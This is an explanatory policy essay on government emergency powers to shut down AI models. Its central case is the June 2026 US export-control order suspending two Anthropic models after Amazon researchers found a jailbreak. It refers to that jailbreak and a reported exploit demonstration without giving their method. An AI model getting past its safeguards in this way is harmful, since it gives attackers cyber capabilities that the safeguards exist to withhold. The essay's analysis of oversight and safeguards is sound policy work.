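# Who defines AI danger and who can revoke emergency powers: safeguards against the abuse of AI safety regulation

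## What is an emergency power over AI, and how can it be abused?

An emergency power is legal authority, triggered by a finding of urgent danger, to act faster or with fewer procedural limits than ordinary law allows. In the United States, presidents and federal agencies hold such powers over trade, industry, disaster relief and public health. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), an emergency power usually means authority to issue a shutdown order, which is a government order to suspend, restrict or switch off an AI model or the data centre that runs it.

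Such orders are new. In June 2026 a US export-control order led the AI company Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide. The outage lasted 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Two proposals would create standing powers specifically for AI. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow, suspend or shut down powerful systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that California's administration proposed a similar state power in November 2026.

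Any of these powers, if strong enough to stop a model that is helping someone build a biological weapon, is also strong enough to stop a harmless model, punish a company that has criticised the government, or remove a competitor of a firm that officials favour. Making the power weaker or slower limits misuse, but it also makes it harder to stop a dangerous model in time.

### General rules and particular orders

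Ordinary regulation sets general rules in advance. An agency publishes a draft rule, takes comments and, once the rule is in force, applies it to every company it covers. Companies can read the rule and plan for it. An emergency power lets the government issue a specific order, often to one company about one product, that is binding before anyone outside government has examined the reasons for it.

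US controls on AI chip exports have used both forms to address the same worry. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a legal memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the sequence. On 26 August 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, sent the chipmaker NVIDIA a letter requiring a licence for exports of certain chips to China and Russia, effective immediately. Six weeks later BIS issued a general rule on exports of AI-relevant chips. NVIDIA redesigned its chips to comply, and in October 2023 BIS prohibited exports of the redesigned versions to China too, this time waiving the usual 30-day waiting period. The two forms therefore differ only in degree, since a general rule can take effect almost as quickly as an order.

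A general rule is still harder to abuse than a letter to one company, because officials who use the rule against an enemy must also apply it to their friends. A company that receives a letter also has no published standard it can use to challenge it.

### False alarms and missed dangers

An official deciding whether to restrict a model can make two kinds of error. A false alarm means restricting a model that was not dangerous in the way claimed, and a missed danger means failing to restrict a dangerous model.

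Suppose an agency receives 1,000 warnings about AI models, of which 20 are true. The agency cannot tell which 20, so it can only rank the warnings by the strength of their evidence. If it acts on just the strongest warnings, it might miss eight dangerous models and stop 10 harmless ones. If it also acts on weaker warnings, it might miss two dangerous models and stop 100 harmless ones. To reduce both errors, the agency needs better evidence, such as a test that distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones more reliably.

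The threshold for issuing an emergency order depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let F be the harm from a false alarm, M the harm from a missed danger, and p the probability that the model is dangerous. If an order would fully prevent M, the official should act when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is greater than F / (F + M). If a missed danger would do 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the official should act at any probability above 1 per cent. Nearly all orders issued close to that threshold will be false alarms, even though each was a reasonable decision.

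This makes abuse hard to detect from results alone, because honest and dishonest agencies alike will stop many harmless models when the risks are catastrophic. An official who wants a pretext can also find one in the formula, since a large enough M justifies action on almost any p, and the official usually supplies the estimate of M.

F depends on how long an outage lasts, since a two-day outage harms a company and its customers far less than a two-year one. When a mistaken order is quick to undo, officials can defend acting on weaker evidence. A good route of appeal can therefore make an emergency power easier to use, so safeguards need not be obstacles to safety.

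### Four kinds of abuse

Abuse means using a power, or declining to use it, for a purpose other than meeting the danger.

Officials can stretch the definition of danger to cover whatever they want to act on. The best-known recent dispute over this concerns the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute on foreign threats, which President Trump used to impose tariffs on imports from around the world. He cited the threats of illegal drugs and persistent trade deficits (Brantingham, Blodger and colleagues, *The Supreme Court Update*, 2026). The Supreme Court ruled against him on 20 February 2026. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the words "regulate" and "importation" in the statute "cannot bear such weight". The government had kept collecting the tariffs until then because the lower-court rulings against it were on hold (SCOTUSblog, *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs*,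 2026). The decision limits what a president may do after declaring an emergency, but it is less useful for arguing that a long-standing trade deficit is not an emergency in the first place.

Selective enforcement means using a general power against some parties and not others for reasons unrelated to the danger. For example, if two models are open to the same jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards), a government might suspend only the one whose maker has criticised it. After the June order, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI regulation, warned of "political favoritism", according to Japan Today's *U.S. order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism*, which adds that the administration had already ended its contracts with Anthropic. A bad relationship is grounds for suspicion but proves nothing by itself. Officials can also enforce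 selectively by leaving a favoured company's dangerous model alone, which is harder to catch because there is no order to challenge.

In regulatory capture, companies steer regulation away from the public interest and towards their own. For example, they might persuade a regulator to take models offline unless they pass a test that only the largest developers can afford. The officials who adopt the test may sincerely believe that it protects the public.

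The fourth abuse is keeping a power after the reason for it has gone. The usual American example is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since then. But Congress let four of the Act's seven original parts expire in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages, so the renewal dates did remove some of the harshest provisions. A closer fit for AI is the emergency that President Obama declared in April 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. In 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI drew on that declaration to require cloud-computing providers to identify foreign customers, as Bullock and colleagues describe. Foreign hacking was still happening, so this was hardly a plain abuse, but it shows that a declaration can stay available for purposes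 nobody had in mind when it was made.

Honest error and abuse need different safeguards. Sounder tests, a second opinion and a quick appeal help an official who believes a mistaken finding, but they do not restrain one who does not care whether the finding is true. The useful measures against abuse are written reasons, equal treatment of like cases, outside review and personal consequences. If the law punishes honest false alarms as misconduct, officials will hesitate and miss real dangers, but if it excuses every bad order as a good-faith mistake, dishonest officials will have a ready defence. Regulatory capture is hard to classify as either error or abuse, because a company may be acting in bad faith while the regulator who trusts it is merely wrong.

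### Which existing US powers could reach an AI model?

The United States has no federal statute written for AI shutdowns, so officials who want to stop a model have to rely on older laws. Bullock and colleagues concluded in 2024 that existing authorities could not support a full system for tracking and licensing advanced AI. A single order against one model is much narrower, and several provisions come closer to allowing it.

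| Authority | Who may use it | Finding required | Possible use against an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, Title I | The President, who has delegated the power to six agencies | The action is necessary or appropriate to national defense; the material is scarce and critical; defense needs cannot otherwise be met without appreciable hardship in the civilian market | Put government orders first; in theory, steer chips away from a developer |
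| DPA, section 705 | The President, through the Commerce Department | The information is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act | Demand records and safety-test results |
| IEEPA | The President | A declared national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad | Block transactions that involve foreign countries or nationals |
| Export Administration Regulations | BIS | For a letter to one company: the activity might lead to a prohibited use or user | Require a licence before foreign persons get access |
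| Communications Act, section 606(c) | The President | A proclaimed war or national emergency, and necessity for national security or defense | Close or seize electronic devices, perhaps including data centres |

The DPA looks like the broadest of these. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, points out that the Act's reach depends on the legal definition of "national defense", which now includes energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that administrations of both parties have used this widening definition to subsidise favoured industries. The complaint has some merit, but Congress itself added energy to the definition, so a president who invokes the Act for oil is following its text. A finding can also be short. In June 2026 President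 Trump invoked the Act for munitions and supply chains on a finding that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

Using the DPA to restrain an AI developer would still go beyond how the law has been used. Bullock and colleagues describe how the government might allocate chips only to companies that meet safety conditions, or order other companies to prioritize different work over frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). They call this unprecedentedly aggressive, and note that no administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. The DPA has been applied directly to AI only once, in a milder way. President Biden's 2023 order used it to require reports on training, security and test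 results, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Opponents had objected that the DPA is about production, not restriction. The memorandum describes that argument as legally dubious.

Congress may narrow the Act. Title I currently requires no declared emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that a House committee voted 41 to 0 in April 2026 to approve H.R. 7688, which would limit Title I's use to a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Most of the Act's authorities were due to lapse on 30 September 2026. An August draft of a stopgap law from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension, and The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that the President was still invoking the Act on 22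 October.

IEEPA sets a higher formal standard because it requires a declared emergency with a foreign source. Presidents often meet that standard. The statute was the sole or main basis for 65 of the 71 emergencies that Bullock and colleagues counted under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Its practical limits are that it covers only dealings with a foreign party and exempts "informational materials", which may or may not include the trained weights of an AI model. The tariff ruling leaves in place the express power to prohibit foreign transactions, but it suggests that the Supreme Court will not read the statute's general words broadly.

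Section 606(c) comes closest to a literal off switch, but it covers devices that emit radio-frequency radiation and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. It is doubtful that a data centre fits that description, and no president had used the provision as of 2024. A 2026 review in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, examined which statutes might let the President require the vetting of AI models before release. It dismissed IEEPA and the Communications Act fairly quickly and treated the DPA as the serious candidate.

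Export controls have the fewest procedural requirements of these powers. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence because a given activity might serve a prohibited end, such as weapons development or a foreign military use. BIS can do this without declaring an emergency or seeking public comment. Bullock and colleagues rated further use of export controls for AI as likely, and this has since happened. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes a growing reliance on these letters and on informal coordination in place of AI-specific legislation. The controls formally concern only foreigners, but they can affect everyone. After the June order, Anthropic had to switch the models off for all users because it could not tell them apart by nationality.

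The same controls generally do not cover software that its maker has already published without restriction, so they mostly do not apply to freely downloadable models. An attempt to close that gap would meet free-speech objections of the kind that defeated export rules on encryption software in the 1990s. A government relying on these controls can therefore cut off access to a closed commercial model within hours but may be unable to restrict an open model that is more dangerous.

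Officials probably chose the export-control letter in June because it had the fewest conditions. If so, tightening the DPA alone, as H.R. 7688 would, may do little to protect AI developers while the export-control letter stays as it is.

### Where a safeguard can act

A safeguard can apply at five points between the first suspicion about a model and the end of an order: definition, evidence, exemption, enforcement and reversal. Definition settles what counts as a danger, and H.R. 7688 lists the emergencies that qualify. Evidence covers who holds the proof and who may check it. Under California's proposal, licensed independent organisations would test models and give the state their unredacted findings. Exemption determines which companies the power cannot touch. The AI Kill Switch Act, for instance, would generally cover only systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to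 develop and that earn their operator at least $500 million a year. Enforcement covers whether officials treat like cases alike and choose a measure in proportion to the danger. Reversal happens when a court strikes down the order, the agency withdraws it or it expires on a fixed date.

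## What happened when the US government suspended two AI models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Most of what outsiders know about the reasons comes from Anthropic, unnamed officials and letters that reporters obtained, so there are two versions of much of the story.

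Published accounts differ on how long the suspension lasted. The order was in force for 18 days, the figure Rasser gives. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days, the figure Maldonado uses in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*. Bove (2026) rounds down to two weeks in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

### The executive order of 2 June

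Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed an order that promised a voluntary approach. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The signed order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a framework through which developers could choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence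 Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials who must be consulted on the framework.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing requirement for new AI models. This prevents officials from citing that section as their authority for licensing, but does not rule out licensing under other powers. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already hold by law, including Commerce's power over exports, and a third prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court. The 60 days ran until 1 August, so neither the test nor the framework had to exist when the dispute began.

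### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive cybersecurity. Before the launch, Anthropic worked with the US government, AISI and private testers to probe Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). One unnamed person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

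Within two days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models. *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* (Hindustan Times) relays a different account from Politico, whose source says Amazon was responding to a government request for feedback. It is therefore unclear whether Amazon prompted the shutdown or the government was already looking into Fable.

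Officials reviewed Amazon's findings with the NSA, which believed they showed a serious vulnerability, according to an unnamed White House official in the same account. On Friday 12 June the administration contacted Anthropic. A person close to the company says officials first tried to reach its chief executive, Dario Amodei, at around noon, and that he joined a discussion about 75 minutes later. In three calls with officials including Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Amodei argued that they had misunderstood a narrow flaw. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time.

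Lutnick wrote that, "until further notice", Anthropic would need an individual licence to export either model anywhere or give any foreign person access, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order took effect at once. Because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, Americans also lost access within hours, even though the order did not bar them from using the models. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

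Reuters and Bloomberg obtained the letter and described it differently. Reuters reported that officials feared the models could reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Both descriptions can be accurate, because he named a kind of risk without disclosing what had persuaded officials that it was real. That risk is also a better explanation than the jailbreak for why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users Anthropic had already selected. Nolan reports that unease grew in the security agencies as Anthropic gave more companies access to Mythos.

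### The legal route

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US statute on exports with both civilian and military uses. He used an is-informed letter, a kind of private notice that BIS had sent to NVIDIA in 2022 and, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), again in 2025. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce normally keeps these letters secret and limits them to dealings with particular customers. It calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

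Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Act that lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The Act limits it to technologies that the government has identified through a process with public notice and comment, so a challenger could object to the controls if Commerce skipped that step. The other provision is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain listed countries, which makes it an odd basis for barring all foreigners, including Canadians and Britons.

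It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model's weights never leave Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown points out that BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. A bill now before Congress would add the missing power to control remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's probable reply, that access might amount to handing over the technology because foreign developers can "distil" a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training a new model on the answers. But the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner a program's object code, the version that a computer runs, as a release of its human-readable source code, even though skilled people can reconstruct the source code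 from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more favorable to the government, calling its legal framework plausible. He suggests answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack could be controlled technology. But Lutnick restricted the models, not particular answers. An order limited to the weights would have had a stronger legal basis, but instead of ordinary users it would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

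Such an order is also hard to challenge in court. Section 4821 of title 50 of the US Code exempts actions under the 2018 Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Commerce therefore does not have the usual duty to invite public comment, and challengers cannot bring the usual claim that an agency acted arbitrarily or ignored the evidence. They can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, for example by denying due process or restricting speech, or that Commerce exceeded the powers Congress gave it. The argument about powers is hard to win. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend an export blacklisting of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, because the company had not shown that Commerce violated a clear statutory command. A judge would therefore have had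 much more room to review whether access is an export than whether the jailbreak was serious.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose whose programmers include Canadians working from Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also invoked IEEPA's protection for "informational materials". Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so there was no longer an order for an injunction to block.

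### The disputed facts

| Question | Anthropic's side | The government's side |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the jailbreak? | It was narrow and revealed minor flaws that were already known (Anthropic) | It made a "cyber weapon" operable, according to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser (Rozenshtein) |
| Could other models do the same? | Yes, and without a jailbreak (Anthropic) | No direct answer in the reported accounts |
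| What was the company told? | It had 90 minutes and no details of the threat (Hindustan Times) | Officials spent hours "begging" it to cooperate (Hindustan Times) |
| Did it refuse a fix? | Nobody asked it to work on one (Hindustan Times) | It refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Sacks (Rozenshtein) |

On 12 June, Anthropic described the jailbreak as a request to read a codebase and fix any flaws. On 30 June, it added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It also reported that in its own tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If the tests are right, the order did not keep this capability from Chinese intelligence, which could get it from a Chinese product.

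However, Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a strong interest in that result. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that a security researcher who reviewed the findings offered some support, telling reporters that they involved questions "normal defenders would ask AI". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also backed Anthropic's position in an open letter on 14 June. But Mayer Brown summarises press reports of a much worse jailbreak that gave access to previously unknown flaws and working attack code. Anyone who has Amazon's report could largely settle this by running the same prompts on other models.

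Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but the basis for the suspicion was unclear. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised it with the company, and that it blocks access from inside China. The block is weak evidence against the suspicion because users can disguise their location. If the suspicion was sound, it would be the best reason for acting the same day, and officials might have been unable to publish the evidence.

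The accounts of the timing are easier to reconcile. If officials first called around noon and the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., there was time for both several hours of argument and a 90-minute deadline. Financial Express also cites a report that officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic, which is consistent with this timeline only if the count starts with Jassy's warning on Thursday.

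Anthropic clearly did not withdraw Fable 5 when officials wanted it to, but the evidence that it refused to repair the model is weak. The repair, which was ready by 30 June, was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Training and testing a classifier within the 90-minute deadline would have been close to impossible, so the demand to fix or withdraw the model was in practice a demand to withdraw it.

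### The terms of release

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick let selected "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He said he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). Fable 5 stayed offline until Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June.

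In return, Lutnick wrote, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on protocols and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes this part of the letter. Anthropic's own list was more detailed, promising government evaluators early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, notice of significant jailbreaks, a "significant compute allocation" for government research, and help in developing a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work.

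Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own AI testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Praise for the old safeguards would be awkward for the department, which had shut the model down over them. But Anthropic is the only source for this praise, which is also consistent with the finding that one technique got past the old safeguards.

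Several of these commitments go well beyond fixing a jailbreak. The executive order had made early government access optional, but Anthropic promised it while Commerce was blocking its two best products. The company had also filed to go public, which gave it a strong reason to settle quickly. HSF Kramer asks how voluntary the review process is after that. It is hard to tell how much the government gained by blocking the products, because Anthropic describes the commitments as partly a continuation of nearly two years of joint testing. Its competitors could still draw a lesson from the case. OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to officials choosing the customers.

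### The case for and against the order

The best defence of the order starts with Anthropic's own warnings. The company had repeatedly described its Mythos-class models as too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5 was safe to sell only if its safeguards held. After a credible partner got past one safeguard within days, officials could reasonably worry, even without evidence of harm, that somebody else would soon find a broader jailbreak. Anthropic itself thought that someone would likely find one eventually. A public rule would have taken far longer than the day or so between Jassy's warning and Lutnick's letter. Mayer Brown finds a factual basis in the public record for the fear of foreign military intelligence, and Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, allows that the order may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern. The restriction also lasted less than three weeks,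 although officials had set no end date.

Critics generally accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic agrees, provided the power rests on a transparent statutory process. The critics object mainly to how blunt the suspension was. Maldonado argues that the government should have told the company about the flaw in confidence and given it a fixed period to fix the problem, escalating only if that failed. She points out that Mythos 5 later came back with restricted access, which shows that a narrower measure than a total shutdown was possible. Her proposal works well for a flaw that nobody is exploiting, but less well if a hostile group already has the jailbreak, because the group could keep using it until the repair is finished.

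The order also had drawbacks for security. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, points out that it hurt people who were using the models to defend computer systems. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that it may also push foreign buyers towards other suppliers, whose models the United States cannot switch off.

### The case at the five control points

The government defined danger in legal terms, without a technical threshold. Lutnick could cite national security and military intelligence, but no published standard stated how capable a model, or how serious a jailbreak, had to be before the government would act. Anthropic concedes that the industry had no agreed scale for jailbreaks either, and is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

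There was a good deal of evidence, but hardly anyone outside the dispute could check it. The government had helped test Fable 5 before launch and consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings. Anthropic says it received the government's evidence only verbally. The order also cut off AISI, which was evaluating the models at the time and could have offered an independent view.

The order never applied to Americans, but at first it exempted no other users. The exemptions of 26 June covered only organisations that the government had approved.

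The hardest point to judge is whether officials treated similar cases alike. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, months after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models. These facts make it reasonable to suspect selective enforcement. That suspicion is weakened by the fact that the warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and that the government soon asked OpenAI to limit a launch as well. But OpenAI received only a request, before its launch, whereas Anthropic received an order with penalties after its launch.

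The government lifted the restriction fairly quickly, but through private bargaining. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence, but it had no expiry date, and there was no published test for what would be enough to end the restriction. Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian account of Reuters' reporting. The department that issued the order therefore also decides whether Anthropic has kept those commitments.

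## Who should be able to declare an emergency, and who should be able to end it?

In June 2026 a single department decided that Anthropic's models were dangerous, wrote the order against them, judged whether the repairs were good enough and chose when to end the order. No other body had to agree. Whether one office should make all those decisions is an old question in constitutional law, and most of the writing on it concerns wars, coups and terrorist attacks. Governments in those cases detained people or ruled by decree, which is far worse than suspending a software product, but the design problem is the same. Somebody has to be able to act before there is time for a debate, and that person may later not want to stop using the emergency powers.

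### Rome, Schmitt and the divided decision

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004), an essay on how democracies should respond to terrorism, describes how the Roman Republic split the decision among several people. In a crisis, the Senate could propose that the two consuls, the ordinary chief executives, appoint a dictator. A consul could not appoint himself, so he had good reason not to hand over power unless the danger was real. The dictator served for at most six months, and nobody could renew his term. He held wide military and police powers, but he depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. Rome had about ninety dictators over three hundred years, and none stayed past his term.

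Sulla and Caesar revived the title of dictator in the first century BC after more than a hundred years of disuse, Sulla without a fixed term and Caesar eventually for life. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, counts the dictatorship among the means Caesar used to break the Republic. The six-month limit had worked among aristocrats who expected to take turns in power, but it could not restrain a general whose army was loyal to him.

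Ackerman keeps the Roman principle that the person who gains the extra power should not also decide whether it is needed and how long it lasts. He does not want to copy the whole system, because a modern country would be foolish to replace an experienced leader just as a crisis begins.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt thought that no constitution could really divide the decision in this way. His *Political Theology* (1922) opens with the line "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." Schmitt reasoned that no legal text can list every danger in advance, so somebody must judge whether the situation is exceptional, and whoever judges stands above the rules because he can suspend them. The need for judgment is hard to deny, since any definition of an AI emergency will leave cases that its drafters did not foresee. But it does not imply that one person must do all the judging, or that the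 person who starts an emergency must also be the one who ends it.

Germany's own experience gives Schmitt some support. Article 48 of the Weimar constitution let the president rule by decree in an emergency, and it let the Reichstag, the parliament, demand that he withdraw the decrees. When the Reichstag did so in July 1930, President Hindenburg dissolved it and reissued them. In February 1933, after the Reichstag building burned, he used the same article to suspend civil liberties at the request of Hitler's government. The 1930 episode matters more here than the usual lesson drawn from Article 48, which is the danger of vague emergency clauses. Parliament had a clear right to end the measures, but that right was worthless because the president could dissolve parliament.

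### Emergency powers inside and outside the law

*Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* sorts the main theories of emergency powers into two camps. Legalists want the law to provide for emergencies and limit the powers it grants. Extralegalists think a serious crisis calls for action outside the law.

In *The Law of the Exception* (2004), the political scientists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino further divide the legalist camp into two models. In the constitutional model, the constitution grants special powers once somebody declares an emergency, as in Rome. In the legislative model, the legislature passes ordinary statutes that give the executive temporary extra powers, and supervises their use. Stable democracies mostly rely on statutes. In a passage that the Niskanen Center quotes, Ferejohn and Pasquino write that unstable democracies use emergency powers far more, often "to protect or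 prolong the incumbent government".

Each model has its own weakness. A constitutional clause tends to be sweeping, because its drafters imagine a fight for the state's survival. Article 16 of the French constitution lets the president decide both that a threat exists and how long the emergency lasts. President de Gaulle invoked it in 1961 against an attempted military insurrection in Algeria. Ackerman thinks he was right to invoke it, but de Gaulle kept the emergency in force for months after the insurrection had failed. A statute's weakness is that it sits among the ordinary laws, attracts little attention, and passes to every later government. President Biden's use of a 2015 declaration about hacking to regulate cloud providers in 2023 is a mild example.

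Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, offers the best-known extralegal theory, the extra-legal measures model. Under this model, an official who believes that only an illegal act can avert a catastrophe commits the act, publicly admits it, and waits for the public's judgment. The public may ratify the act, for example through an indemnity law or by re-electing the official, or it may punish him. Gross counts on the uncertainty of that judgment to deter officials who are not sure the act is necessary. President Lincoln came close to this model at the start of the Civil War, when he suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court examine one's detention, and afterwards put the matter to Congress.

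The model appeals because it keeps emergency measures from becoming legal precedent. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from their homes on the west coast. Justice Jackson, in dissent, compared the principle the Court had approved to "a loaded weapon" that any later official could pick up. The Court did not repudiate the decision until 2018. On Gross's view, it would have been better for the government to act unlawfully and answer for it than for judges to stretch the Constitution to permit the exclusion.

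Ackerman objects that once officials treat breaking the law as a virtue, they have a strong incentive to keep the public frightened enough to forgive them. The model also depends on officials admitting that they broke the law. The public never gets to judge an official who breaks it in secret or who claims that an existing statute permits his actions. Officials can nearly always make that claim, as Commerce Secretary Lutnick did in June.

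In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend a version of legalism in which judges and legislators mostly defer to the executive in an emergency. They argue that the executive will make mistakes, but that judges and legislators would probably make more, because the executive has better information, can keep secrets and can move quickly. These advantages grow during a crisis, so they think deference should grow too. They also doubt that fear distorts policy as badly as civil libertarians suppose, since fear can be a sensible response to a new danger.

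Their case is good in the first days of an emergency but weakens with time. After six months, speed matters little, and the executive may be better informed only because it has not shared what it knows. Deference also assumes that the executive is trying to meet the danger. *Manufactured Emergencies* (2020) argues that partisanship, legislative gridlock and the ease of manipulating information have made it tempting for presidents to invent crises. Judicial deference gives the most room to presidents who invent them.

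*The Bound Executive* (2021) found that legislatures, courts and regional governments often constrained national executives during the 2020 pandemic. That counts against the claim that checks vanish in a crisis. But a pandemic lasts for years, so it is a poor test of what the other branches can do in the first 48 hours.

### Ackerman's escalator

Ackerman wants to let the executive act quickly and then withdraw its emergency powers on a schedule. He distinguishes two reasons for having such powers. The traditional reason is existential: an invader or a conspiracy may destroy the state, so no measure should be ruled out. He thinks that a terrorist attack, even a terrible one, does not threaten the state's existence. The government will survive, but it needs a short period of strong action to prevent a second attack and reassure a frightened public. The risk in such cases is that the government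 "will be too strong in the long run".

His proposal, which he calls the supermajoritarian escalator, has these steps:

| Stage | Who must approve | Votes needed to continue, in a full House of 435 | House members who can end the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week, or two weeks if the legislature is away | The president alone | None | None needed, because the emergency lapses by itself |
| Next two months | A simple majority | 218 | 218 |
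| Next two months | 60 per cent | 261 | 175 |
| Next two months | 70 per cent | 305 | 131 |
| Every two months after that | 80 per cent | 348 | 88 |

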